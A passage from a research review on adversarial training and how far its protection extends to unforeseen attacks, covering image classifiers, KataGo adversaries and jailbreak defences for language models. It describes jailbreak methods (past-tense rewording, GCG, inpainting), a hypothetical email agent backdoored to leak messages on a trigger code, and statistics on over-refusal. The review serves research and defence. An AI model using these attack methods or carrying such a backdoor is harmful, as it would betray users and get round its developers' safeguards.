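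Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, against an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. During training, the attack started from a random point within that limit and took seven steps of 2 levels each. The network labelled 87.3 per cent of unattacked test images correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent for the same kind of network after ordinary training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1 per cent under the one-step attack, 50.0 per cent under seven steps and 45.8 per cent under twenty.

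The protection also depended on the method of the training attack and the size of its changes. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks with a large $\varepsilon$, the networks had no resistance to PGD. An MNIST network trained on changes of up to 0.3 resisted changes within that limit, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the changes were slightly larger.

A weak attack can make a defence look much better than it is. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 models. Under a one-step attack on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 56.0 per cent, as did another defence that combines several networks with deliberately diverse predictions. Under a multi-step attack, the adversarially trained network scored 48.3 per cent and the other defence 12.2 per cent.

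Researchers have since standardised the test. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench, a public collection of results that uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. The collection lists 98 CIFAR-10 models for the 8-level limit per pixel but only 20 for a limit on straight-line distance, so researchers know much more about the first type of change.

Progress on the standard test has been slow for networks of a given size. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a recent method, used on the common WideResNet-34-10 network, had an accuracy on CIFAR-10 of about 86 per cent without an attack and between 48 and 50 per cent under the strongest tests. The tests have become harder since 2017, so the improvement since then is larger than the difference in accuracy. Larger, carefully designed networks do substantially better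 than compact ones, according to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study of how to pass robustness from large networks to small ones.

### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD makes training slow because every step needs another gradient calculation. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to one-step training and found that it could work, but that small changes to the procedure sometimes removed all the protection. In this failure, which they named catastrophic overfitting, the model resists the one-step attack it trained on but fails completely against a multi-step attack, even though both attacks stay within the same limit.

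Their CIFAR-10 results show an abrupt failure. The last column gives accuracy under a 50-step attack with ten random restarts, where each pixel can change by at most 8 levels.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 levels from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 10 levels from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16 levels from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
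| Multi-step (PGD) | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues attribute the failures to training on too narrow a set of changes. A step of 8 levels from the original image moves every pixel to the limit, up or down. A step of 16 levels does the same from any starting point, once the attack has cut the change back to the limit. The model therefore trains only on images at the corners of the allowed set, and a multi-step attack can still find errors inside it. A random start followed by a step of 10 levels also produces images inside the set. Training this way took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for a similarly accelerated version of PGD training.

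The random start was only a partial fix. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that it did not solve the problem for larger changes. With a limit of 16 levels, one-step training with a random start gave 22 per cent accuracy under a multi-step attack, against 31 per cent for PGD training. The paper also offered a different explanation for why the random start helps, namely that it makes the total change smaller on average, and the slope is a better guide over shorter distances. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start only delayed the collapse, from about the 20th pass through the training data to about the 70th.

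Researchers now have several further remedies, including penalties during training, step sizes that adjust to each image, and starting points carried over from earlier attacks. But *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes fast training as susceptible to catastrophic overfitting, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) returned to the problem in November. *SORA* (2026), another study of fast training, describes how accuracy under the multi-step attack falls to zero within a few passes through the data, while accuracy under the one-step attack rises sharply. A developer who tracked only accuracy under the attack used in training would think the model was improving quickly.

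### Robust overfitting

A model can also overfit when the attack is strong and stays the same from training to testing. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks with PGD and tested them throughout training on new images attacked with PGD. In ordinary deep learning, accuracy on new images tends to keep improving even after the network has fitted its training set. In adversarial training, the loss on attacked training images kept falling, but after a certain point the networks did increasingly badly on attacked test images. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting.

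On CIFAR-10, the error rate under attack fell to a low of 43.2 per cent shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update), then rose to 51.4 per cent by the end of training. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 levels, the error rate rose from 62.7 to 85.5 per cent.

The simplest remedy, called early stopping, is to keep the version of the network that did best on attacked images outside the training set. Its success cast doubt on several years of apparent progress. Plain PGD training with early stopping matched the published error rate of TRADES, 43.4 per cent, although TRADES was then a leading improvement on PGD training. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its error rate rose to 50.6 per cent. Most other standard remedies did no better than early stopping. The exception was adding unlabelled images, which sometimes produced a better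 network but gave very erratic results.

The two kinds of overfitting correspond roughly to the two errors that Hu and colleagues later distinguished in language models. Catastrophic overfitting comes from a poor search around each example, and robust overfitting from having too few examples. During training, robustness collapses suddenly in catastrophic overfitting and declines gradually in robust overfitting. The two may still share a mechanism, since *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links both to the network losing features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Robust overfitting remains unsolved. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* calls it a central failure mode of adversarial training and notes that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve it.

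### When the type of change differs

All these results concern one type of change, a small adjustment to each pixel. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied attackers who can choose between types of change, and showed that resisting one type can require being vulnerable to another.

Tramèr and Boneh's proof uses an artificial task in which one strong feature usually indicates the right label and a great many weak features each favour it only slightly. An attacker who can change every feature a little can reverse all the weak ones but not the strong one, so a defender should rely on the strong one. The weak features are the better guide against an attacker who can make one large change, because that can flip the strong feature but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones. No classifier can resist both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proved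 that any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two, is at least 50 per cent, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They point out that real data are far more complex, so the proof doesn't establish that such conflicts are unavoidable in practice.

Their experiments did show a trade-off, though a milder one. A CIFAR-10 network trained on small changes to every pixel (up to 4 levels) was 71 per cent accurate against that attack. Against small rotations and shifts of the image, its accuracy was about 9 per cent, barely better than the 6 per cent of an undefended network. Its accuracy was about 19 per cent against an attack limited only by the total change, which allows large changes to a few pixels. A network trained against this total-change attack transferred much better, with 53 per cent accuracy against small changes to every pixel.

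Training on two types of attack at once helped a good deal. One network trained on both pixel changes and rotations was 65.7 per cent accurate when the attacker could pick the more harmful of the two for each image. Tramèr and Boneh then combined the attacks, rotating each image by part of the allowed amount and using the rest of the allowance to change its pixels. Accuracy fell to 56.0 per cent. On MNIST, the same combination reduced accuracy from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent.

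MNIST also provided an example of protection that only appeared to transfer. Mądry and colleagues had reported that their network resisted changes measured by straight-line distance, which it had not trained on. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network in the same way and found that gradient-based attacks of this kind mostly failed, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 11.3 per cent, hardly above the 8.5 per cent of an undefended network. The network had learned to ignore any pixel below a brightness threshold, so small changes to a black pixel had no effect on the loss. The gradient there was zero and gave the attack no direction to follow, but a larger change could still cross the threshold and fool the network.

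### Unforeseen attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran a broader test with held-out attacks in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained 48 networks on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and tested them against attacks that included artificial fog, artificial snow, warping and distortions of the compressed image file. An optimiser chose the details of each attack, such as the direction and brightness of the snowflakes, to do the most damage. A network scores 100 against an attack if it matches the best results from training directly on that attack.

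An undefended network scored 14.0 on average over six held-out attacks. Training on changes of up to 4 levels per pixel raised this average to 42.3. Raising the limit to 32 levels increased the score against the training attack from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the held-out average to 31.8. A developer who tested only against the training attack would have chosen the 32-level network, even though it did worse against the held-out attacks.

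Some protection transferred to attacks the networks had not trained on. The best networks trained on a single type of change, measured by straight-line distance, scored 50.7 on these held-out attacks. They improved a great deal against snow and warping, which look nothing like the changes they trained on, but not against fog. Their accuracy on unattacked photographs fell from 86.7 to 76.8 per cent. Adding a second type of change to the training doubled the computation but raised the held-out score only to 50.9.

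Dong and colleagues likewise found that adversarially trained networks were the most robust in their benchmark and had some resistance under threat models other than the one they were trained for. The benchmark measured changes in only two ways, by the largest change to any pixel and by straight-line distance, so it is a narrower test of transfer than fog or rotation. Together with Kang and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that adversarial training usually gives some resistance to unfamiliar attacks, but much less than to familiar ones.

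A developer could respond by training on each new attack type as it appears. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) found that doing this naively makes the model weaker against earlier attacks. They proved that the gap in robustness between two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the model's raw output scores, so they penalized that movement during both initial training and later updates. In tests on three image datasets and more than 100 combinations of attacks, the penalty improved accuracy under attack and added little training time. This makes it easier to protect against new attacks without losing protection against old ones, but someone still has to discover each new attack first.

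### How a superhuman Go program loses

Image classifiers make some mistakes even without an attacker, so more capable systems might be harder to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it searches ahead before each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

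Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. After training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search.

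The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. A new adversary trained against that version found a different exploit. It led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the previous move. This "cyclic" attack won 95.7 per cent of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched program, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting that can take over an hour per move.

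The adversary plays Go so badly that it loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Why Go is a strong test

Go should be one of the easier games or tasks in which to make a program robust. A loss is unambiguous, so researchers don't need a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. The developer can generate as many training games as the computing budget allows. An attacker can only make legal moves, and so has far fewer options than a user writing a prompt. Resisting attacks also doesn't inherently conflict with playing well, because the aim is to beat any opponent. A chatbot, by contrast, can resist attacks by refusing harmless requests, which makes it less useful.

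The cyclic attack is easy for people to understand, and an experienced player can quickly teach a novice to defend against it. A program that had really learned this defense should therefore handle a ring of stones whatever its size or position.

### Three defences and new adversaries

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adversarial training by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's practice games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against one resulting version, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, using a slightly different ring of stones.

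Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own programme, which by then included more than twice as much adversarial training as before. The second, iterated adversarial training, alternated between training the adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against the adversary, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This tested whether the network's design was causing the weakness.

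The table gives the adversaries' win rates, with KataGo's search budget in brackets where it applies to a specific result.

| Defence | Known attacks | Newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 version | 0% | 91% with a new exploit (512 visits); 65% with a cyclic attack (4,096) |
| Same programme, May 2024 version | Not listed separately | 56% with a cyclic attack (65,536) |
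| Nine rounds of iterated training | Low single digits | 81% with a cyclic attack (512); 42% with another (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% with a cyclic attack (65,536) |

The new exploit in the first row got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rules then stopped it from taking a stone back. Training the adversary that used this exploit took 6 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added examples of this exploit and of a recent cyclic attack to the program's training, but Tseng and colleagues found another cyclic attack that beat the May version in more than half of their games.

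Iterated training showed most clearly how protection depends on the attacks used in training. In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against the latest adversary, and the final version also beat all the earlier adversaries. But every adversary in the series used some form of the cyclic attack. They differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, which hardly matters to a human defender. Tseng and colleagues then trained a separate adversary outside the nine rounds. It won 81 per cent of games against the defended program at 512 visits, with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train that program.

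Iterated training increased the computation needed for a reliable attack but did not prevent one. At 4,096 visits that same adversary won only 4 per cent of games, and further training barely helped, whereas the original cyclic attack had carried over easily to higher search budgets. The last adversary from the nine rounds took more computation to train, 26 per cent as much as the defended program, but it still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

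The vision transformer result suggests that the network's design is not the main cause of the weakness. The original adversary won a few games against the transformer without further training. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only opponents like itself may never reach the positions in which it fails. If so, part of the weakness may be specific to programs trained this way, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable.

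Defending against any fixed attack took little computation, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the whole class. Finding those attacks was the bottleneck. In the iterated experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, and the nine rounds produced only variations on one idea. Tseng and colleagues also suggest changing the threat model, which let attackers train indefinitely against a program that never changed. A defender that kept learning during the attack would be a harder target.

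## Language models tested on attacks left out of their training

Researchers test language models much as Kang and colleagues tested image classifiers, by training on some kinds of attack and testing on others. The results depend on how researchers divide attacks into kinds. Two prompts that hide the same request in different codes could count as one kind or two, and a defence that stops both looks more impressive if they count as two.

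### A filter for injuries in fiction

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tried to build a classifier that would extremely rarely miss an injury to a character in a story. A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. The classifier scored how likely each new sentence was to introduce an injury, and the software discarded any sentence that scored too high.

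The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors tried to write passages describing an injury that the classifier would miss. In the second, GPT-3, a large language model, paraphrased the contractors' passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements, starting with those that would lower the score most. The three rounds produced about 19,000 training examples.

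This training roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find a failure. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes against the original classifier to 26 minutes against the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 44-minute average runs from 31 to 67. After the training, a contractor with the tool could still find more than two failures an hour.

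A test on ordinary passages did not show the improvement. Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new passages that nobody had written as attacks, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these injuries, a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. The test did not measure how long either classifier could withstand a determined contractor.

Some protection carried over between attacks. A classifier trained only on the contractors' unaided attacks took longer to beat with the tool than the original classifier did. This is a fairly easy case of transfer, since people wrote both sets of attacks with the same goal.

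The remaining failures also seemed milder. In the worst of ten examples that Ziegler and colleagues examined for the final classifier, a character arrives in the afterlife and sees her father there, which only implies that he has died. But when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, using different tricks from the contractors', they got descriptions of direct injury past it. The failures had therefore seemed milder partly because of how the contractors attacked. Most passages that got past the final classifier also got past the earlier ones, which suggests that these weaknesses were present from the start and that three rounds of attacks had not exposed them.

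### Past-tense requests

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) introduced the past-tense jailbreak in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They took 100 harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one as a question about how people did such things in the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any drew a harmful answer.

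The success rate per request on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, rose from 1 per cent for the plain wording to 88 per cent. A single rewording was enough for 57 per cent of requests. The rate rose from 0 to 53 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0 to 27 per cent on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. GPT-4 was the judge for these figures. With a stricter judge, the rate for GPT-4o was 65 per cent, which is still a clear failure of refusal training.

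One of the eight models, R2D2, had been adversarially trained against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that uses the model's gradients to build a string of odd characters and adds it to a harmful request. The past-tense attack succeeded on 98 per cent of requests to R2D2, the highest rate of the eight. This shows that training against an elaborate attack can leave a model open to a very simple one. It doesn't show that adversarial training made R2D2 weaker, since its developers had started from a different model and it already complied with 23 per cent of the plain requests.

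Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted a known attack better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo but was more vulnerable to an unfamiliar one. GCG strings built for another model worked on 47 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1 per cent of requests to GPT-4o. By the same judge, rewording requests in the past tense worked on 47 per cent of those to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65 per cent of those to GPT-4o.

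A developer who knows about the gap can easily close it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They mixed varying amounts of ordinary conversation into the training data. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success, per request | Harmless requests refused |
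|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The patch also worked on harmful requests the model had not trained on. But the training and test prompts were all in the past tense, so the experiment did not test whether the model also became better at refusing requests that were translated or reworded in some other way. Even a change of tense affects models differently. Putting requests in the future tense worked for 61 per cent of them on GPT-4o but only 5 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

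When the patch stopped the attack completely, it also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that resembled harmful ones from 3 to 22 per cent. With a smaller share of refusals in the training data, that rate only doubled, but the attack still worked on about a quarter of harmful requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would probably improve this trade-off.

### Variants of a known jailbreak

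If patching is this easy, a developer might do better to patch quickly than to try to anticipate every attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on six jailbreak strategies in *Rapid Response*. They assumed the developer sees one successful example of each strategy after release. A language model then writes 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at a range of harmful requests. The developer uses these imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts to train a guardrail that checks each prompt before the chatbot receives it.

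This reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same six strategies by 99.6 per cent, averaged over three chatbots. Peng and colleagues set the guardrail's threshold so that refusals on the training data stayed at their previous level, and refusals of ordinary user prompts rose only slightly in the test. When the guardrail trained on the imitations, about 1.3 per cent of attacks succeeded across all the tests, compared with about 12 per cent when it trained on repeated copies of the original examples.

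Peng and colleagues also tested variants of each strategy that the guardrail had not seen. For a strategy that writes requests in code, the variant used a different code. For one that hides a request inside a programming task, the variant hid it inside a paragraph of prose. The trained guardrail reduced the success of these variants by 93.6 per cent. Another defence, built from the same examples, used automatically written text patterns to recognise the attacks. It also worked well on familiar attacks, but it lost much more of its effect on the variants than the guardrail did.

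The paper calls these variants "out-of-distribution", but the training included at least one example of every strategy in the test. The experiment therefore measures protection against a jailbreaker who modifies a known method, not someone who invents a new one.

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) comes closer to testing new methods. A classifier was trained without one type of jailbreak and then tested on that type. The more a jailbreak's strategy differed from those in the training data, the less likely the classifier was to catch it. The size of the training set explains part of the variation, because leaving out role-play, the most common type, also removed the most examples. Even so, the result suggests that the high success against variants in Peng and colleagues' tests would not fully carry over to unfamiliar strategies.

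*Rapid Poison* reports that production systems already use rapid response, including Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections that the company applies to some of its more capable models. Rapid response works only if the developer notices a new jailbreak, and at least one attack has to succeed first. Peng and colleagues therefore consider it better suited to misuse that requires a long series of harmful answers than to cases where a single answer could cause great damage.

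### Five attacks on the same model

Comparisons between attacks are most informative when the model, the harmful requests and the judge stay the same. Hu and colleagues provided such a comparison for Llama 3 8B, using 100 harmful requests and five attacks:

- GCG adds a machine-optimised string to the request;
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly in response to the target's answers;
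- best-of-N makes many random alterations to the request;
- the direct attack asks the plain question many times, in case one answer slips through;
- inpainting has a diffusion language model write prompts that could plausibly have led to a given harmful answer.

Each figure below is the share of the 100 requests on which an attack worked at least once. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of the five attacks worked on it.

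| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion-generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
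| Combined method | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

Continuous adversarial training, which shifts the numbers that represent a prompt's words, reduced the success rate of best-of-N from 99 per cent to zero, even though the training involved no random alterations to text. Inpainting still succeeded on 88 per cent of requests. The training's search evidently missed most prompts of the kind inpainting produces, although it could shift the numbers practically without limit. The other four attacks together broke at most 17 of the 100 requests, so a developer who tested with only those four would have thought the model fairly safe.

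Training only on prompts written by the diffusion model had nearly the opposite effect. Inpainting succeeded on 23 per cent of requests, but best-of-N still succeeded on 88 per cent. Both training methods had an any-attack rate of 88 per cent, but the earlier one left the model open mainly to natural-sounding prompts unlike those in its training data, and this one mainly to random changes in the wording of a request.

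Hu and colleagues' combined method searches for harmful shifts around each diffusion-generated prompt. It lowered the any-attack rate to 36 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the next best method, MixAT, which trains on both shifted numbers and text attacks. On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger open model, the rates were 18 per cent for the combined method, 75 per cent for MixAT and 93 per cent for continuous adversarial training.

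These figures make the combined method look more general than the evidence supports. Inpainting broke all the earlier defences in the comparison, but the combined method trained on prompts produced in the same way, by conditioning a diffusion model on a harmful answer. The inpainting column is therefore a held-out test for continuous adversarial training but not for the combined method. Similarly, the GCG column is not a held-out test for MixAT, because MixAT used GCG in training.

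Without inpainting, the combined method's advantage mostly disappears. The other four attacks' success rates against it add up to 18 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for continuous adversarial training. It blocked more PAIR attacks and fewer GCG attacks. The table shows that a developer can add protection against inpainting without losing much protection against the other attacks, which is useful but narrower than general robustness. Past-tense rewording and translation, the two failures that Hu and colleagues use to motivate their work, would each have made a good held-out test, but neither is among the five attacks.

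A further experiment showed that the generated training prompts had to be effective at drawing out harmful answers, and that natural-sounding text about a harmful subject was not enough. Hu and colleagues had the diffusion model write 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and trained one model on the 16 most effective and another on the 16 least effective. With both models tuned to answer a similar share of harmless prompts, inpainting succeeded on 22 per cent of requests to the first and 61 per cent of requests to the second. This result does not show whether a greater variety of effective prompts would protect against other attacks.

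The table also includes circuit breakers, a method that redirects a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. It did well against GCG and PAIR but poorly against best-of-N. Peng and colleagues note that attackers publicly broke it within hours of its release.

### Perturbing the model's internal activations

Latent adversarial training searches for failures by changing a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes an input. The early layers process an unaltered input, and the attacker then changes the resulting activations before the later layers use them. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker changes the input itself.

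Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

$f$ stands for the early layers and $g$ for the later ones, so $f(x_i)$ is the list of activations for input $x_i$. The rest is the same as in the ordinary min-max objective, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change to the activations. Ordinary adversarial training would replace $f(x_i) + \delta_i$ with $f(x_i + \delta_i)$.

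The hope is that many different inputs lead to similar activations. In the bookshop example, a customer could ask for the novel's ending in thousands of ways. If the model represents all of them as something like a request to reveal the ending, one change to the activations could stand in for many prompts nobody has thought of. Some changes will produce activations that no real input could cause. Casper and colleagues accept this because they use the changes only to prepare the model for unknown inputs, not to defend against an attacker with access to the activations.

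They first tested the method on an image classifier, using 18 held-out attacks from a later version of Kang and colleagues' benchmark. They trained many versions of the classifier and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary images and under attack. All the best trade-offs between the two came from latent adversarial training. By their summary measure, it improved on the original classifier by 68 per cent more than ordinary adversarial training did. Training on small pixel changes usually made the classifier less robust to the held-out attacks, though it sometimes made it more robust.

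The benefit was much smaller for text. Casper and colleagues returned to the injury-detection task and tested on the human-written attacks that Ziegler and colleagues had collected, which none of the compared methods had trained on. By a similar measure, the improvement from latent adversarial training was only 1.1 per cent greater than the improvement from perturbing the numbers that represent the words. Latent adversarial training did best for users who want a balance between accuracy on ordinary text and resistance to attacks, but it was not the best method in every case.

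Both comparisons also relied on choosing a suitable layer to perturb. Casper and colleagues tried several, looking for high accuracy both with and without attacks. For the text classifier, they chose the third of 24 layers. A developer who doesn't know what future attacks will look like has less information to guide this choice.

Hu and colleagues' comparison includes a version of the method for chatbots. It stopped best-of-N completely and nearly stopped the direct attack without needing examples of either, so it protected against some unseen failures. But inpainting still succeeded on 94 per cent of requests, slightly more than after continuous adversarial training. Moving the search inside the model wasn't enough by itself to cover prompts that read like ordinary language.

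### Training on fifteen plain requests

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. It found that a model can learn to reject many kinds of jailbreak without seeing any in training. In one experiment, the only harmful training data was 15 undisguised requests, used alongside 15 harmless prompts.

The method leaves the model's original weights unchanged. It selects 20 per cent of the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one, and learns to strengthen or weaken each head's output depending on the prompt. Training encourages the model to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones as usual. The refusals come from the model's own earlier behaviour, so the method mainly extends a response the model already gives to some harmful requests.

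Obidov and colleagues tested five open models on nine types of static prompt, one of which, the plain harmful request, was used in training. The defended models rejected 96.4 per cent of the prompts on average. On the eight types left out of training, they rejected an average of about 96 per cent, compared with about 69 per cent for the same models without the defence. When the training used three types of harmful prompt, including human-written jailbreaks and GCG strings, the overall average was almost the same, at 96.6 per cent.

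This is strong evidence that protection can extend well beyond the training examples. It is still compatible with Hu and colleagues' findings because of which attacks the test included. Six of the eight held-out types use machine-optimised text, and models given continuous adversarial training had also done well against an attack of this kind that they weren't trained on. The other two, human-written jailbreaks and PAIR, succeeded somewhat more often on average. None of the nine types came from inpainting, which succeeded so often against the models in Hu and colleagues' comparison.

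The attack prompts were also not adapted to the defended models. Obidov and colleagues ran a second test in which GCG and PAIR adapted their prompts directly to models defended in the same way, again with 15 plain harmful requests in the training data. The average rejection rate was 85.2 per cent for these two adaptive attacks and about 94.7 per cent for their static versions, so adapting the attacks raised their success rate from about 5 to 15 per cent. Results varied a lot between models. Each adaptive attack succeeded about 28 per cent of the time on DeepSeek-7B, whereas adaptive GCG succeeded only 3 per cent of the time on Gemma 3 27B.

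### Over-refusal

A defence that rejects nearly every attack may also reject most harmless prompts, so the attack success rate alone can make a poor defence look excellent. Obidov and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning to the same five models, using 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. The fine-tuned models rejected 96.1 per cent of attacks, close to the figure for the attention-head method. But they gave helpful answers to only 24.6 per cent of harmless prompts, down from about 99 per cent before the fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 answered only 4.4 per cent helpfully.

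Harmless prompts that sound dangerous are a harder test. XSTest, a standard collection of such prompts, includes questions like how to shoot a goal in football. Ordinary fine-tuning led the five models to refuse about 82 per cent of these prompts on average. The attention-head method, trained on plain requests, raised the refusal rate only from about 9 to 10 per cent, so better resistance to static attacks doesn't always require refusing many more harmless prompts.

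The methods in Hu and colleagues' comparison had larger side effects. Llama 3 8B complied with 66 per cent of XSTest prompts before adversarial training and 46 per cent after either continuous adversarial training or the combined method. It complied with 54 per cent after training only on diffusion-generated prompts. With circuit breakers it complied with 67 per cent, but that method's training data included XSTest, so the figure is not fairly comparable.

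This loss doesn't show up in tests of general knowledge. After training with the combined method, Llama 3 8B scored 63.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 63.8 per cent before. The model had kept its knowledge but answered less often. A developer can reduce the loss by giving more weight to the penalty for changing ordinary answers, but this weakens the protection. Hu and colleagues report that when they tuned the combined method so that the model complied nearly as often as the original, it was about as robust to inpainting as models trained with earlier adversarial methods.

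How much over-refusal matters depends on the application. Ziegler and colleagues' filter rejected about a quarter of harmless passages without significantly reducing the quality of the stories, because the story model could propose another sentence. When a chatbot refuses a harmless question, however, the user is left without an answer.

### Planted behaviours

Failures are hardest to find when almost no ordinary prompt would reveal them. One example is a trojan, or backdoor, which is a behaviour that someone plants in a model by tampering with its training data. It appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph or a certain phrase in a prompt. A red team that doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to come across it.

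Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in their image classifier, four triggered by artificial patches and four by natural features of the images. They then trained it further on clean images, without using any of the triggers. Latent adversarial training brought a 68 per cent greater improvement than ordinary adversarial training for the patches, but only a 1.5 per cent greater improvement for the natural features. In the text classifier, where the trojans were specific mislabelled passages, the advantage was 1 per cent.

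In language models that generate text, both kinds of adversarial training sometimes did harm. In some settings, training without a trojan's trigger made the model more likely to respond to that trigger. Casper and colleagues compare this with the finding by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) that adversarial training can fail to remove a problem when the inputs that cause it differ from the attacks used in training.

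A planted behaviour can survive in this way even while it becomes rarer in tests. Suppose someone has trained an email agent to leak messages whenever a certain product code appears, and the agent sometimes also leaks them for similar codes. A red team finds a few of the similar codes, and the developer trains the agent to behave well on them. The agent could learn to ignore the planted instruction altogether, or it could learn to distinguish the exact code from similar ones. In the second case, the red team's next search would find fewer leaks, but anyone who knew the exact code could still cause a leak every time.

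## Whether more varied training attacks give wider protection

The red team in the product-code example could train the agent only on the leaks it found. A language model trained to write attacks can produce thousands that work, but these may be versions of a few tricks, so a large number of attacks doesn't guarantee broad coverage.

### How a model learns to write attacks

Most of the attack generators in this section learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the form of reinforcement learning in the training loop described earlier, which favours attacks that score above their group's average. It weights each attack $i$ by its advantage:

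$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

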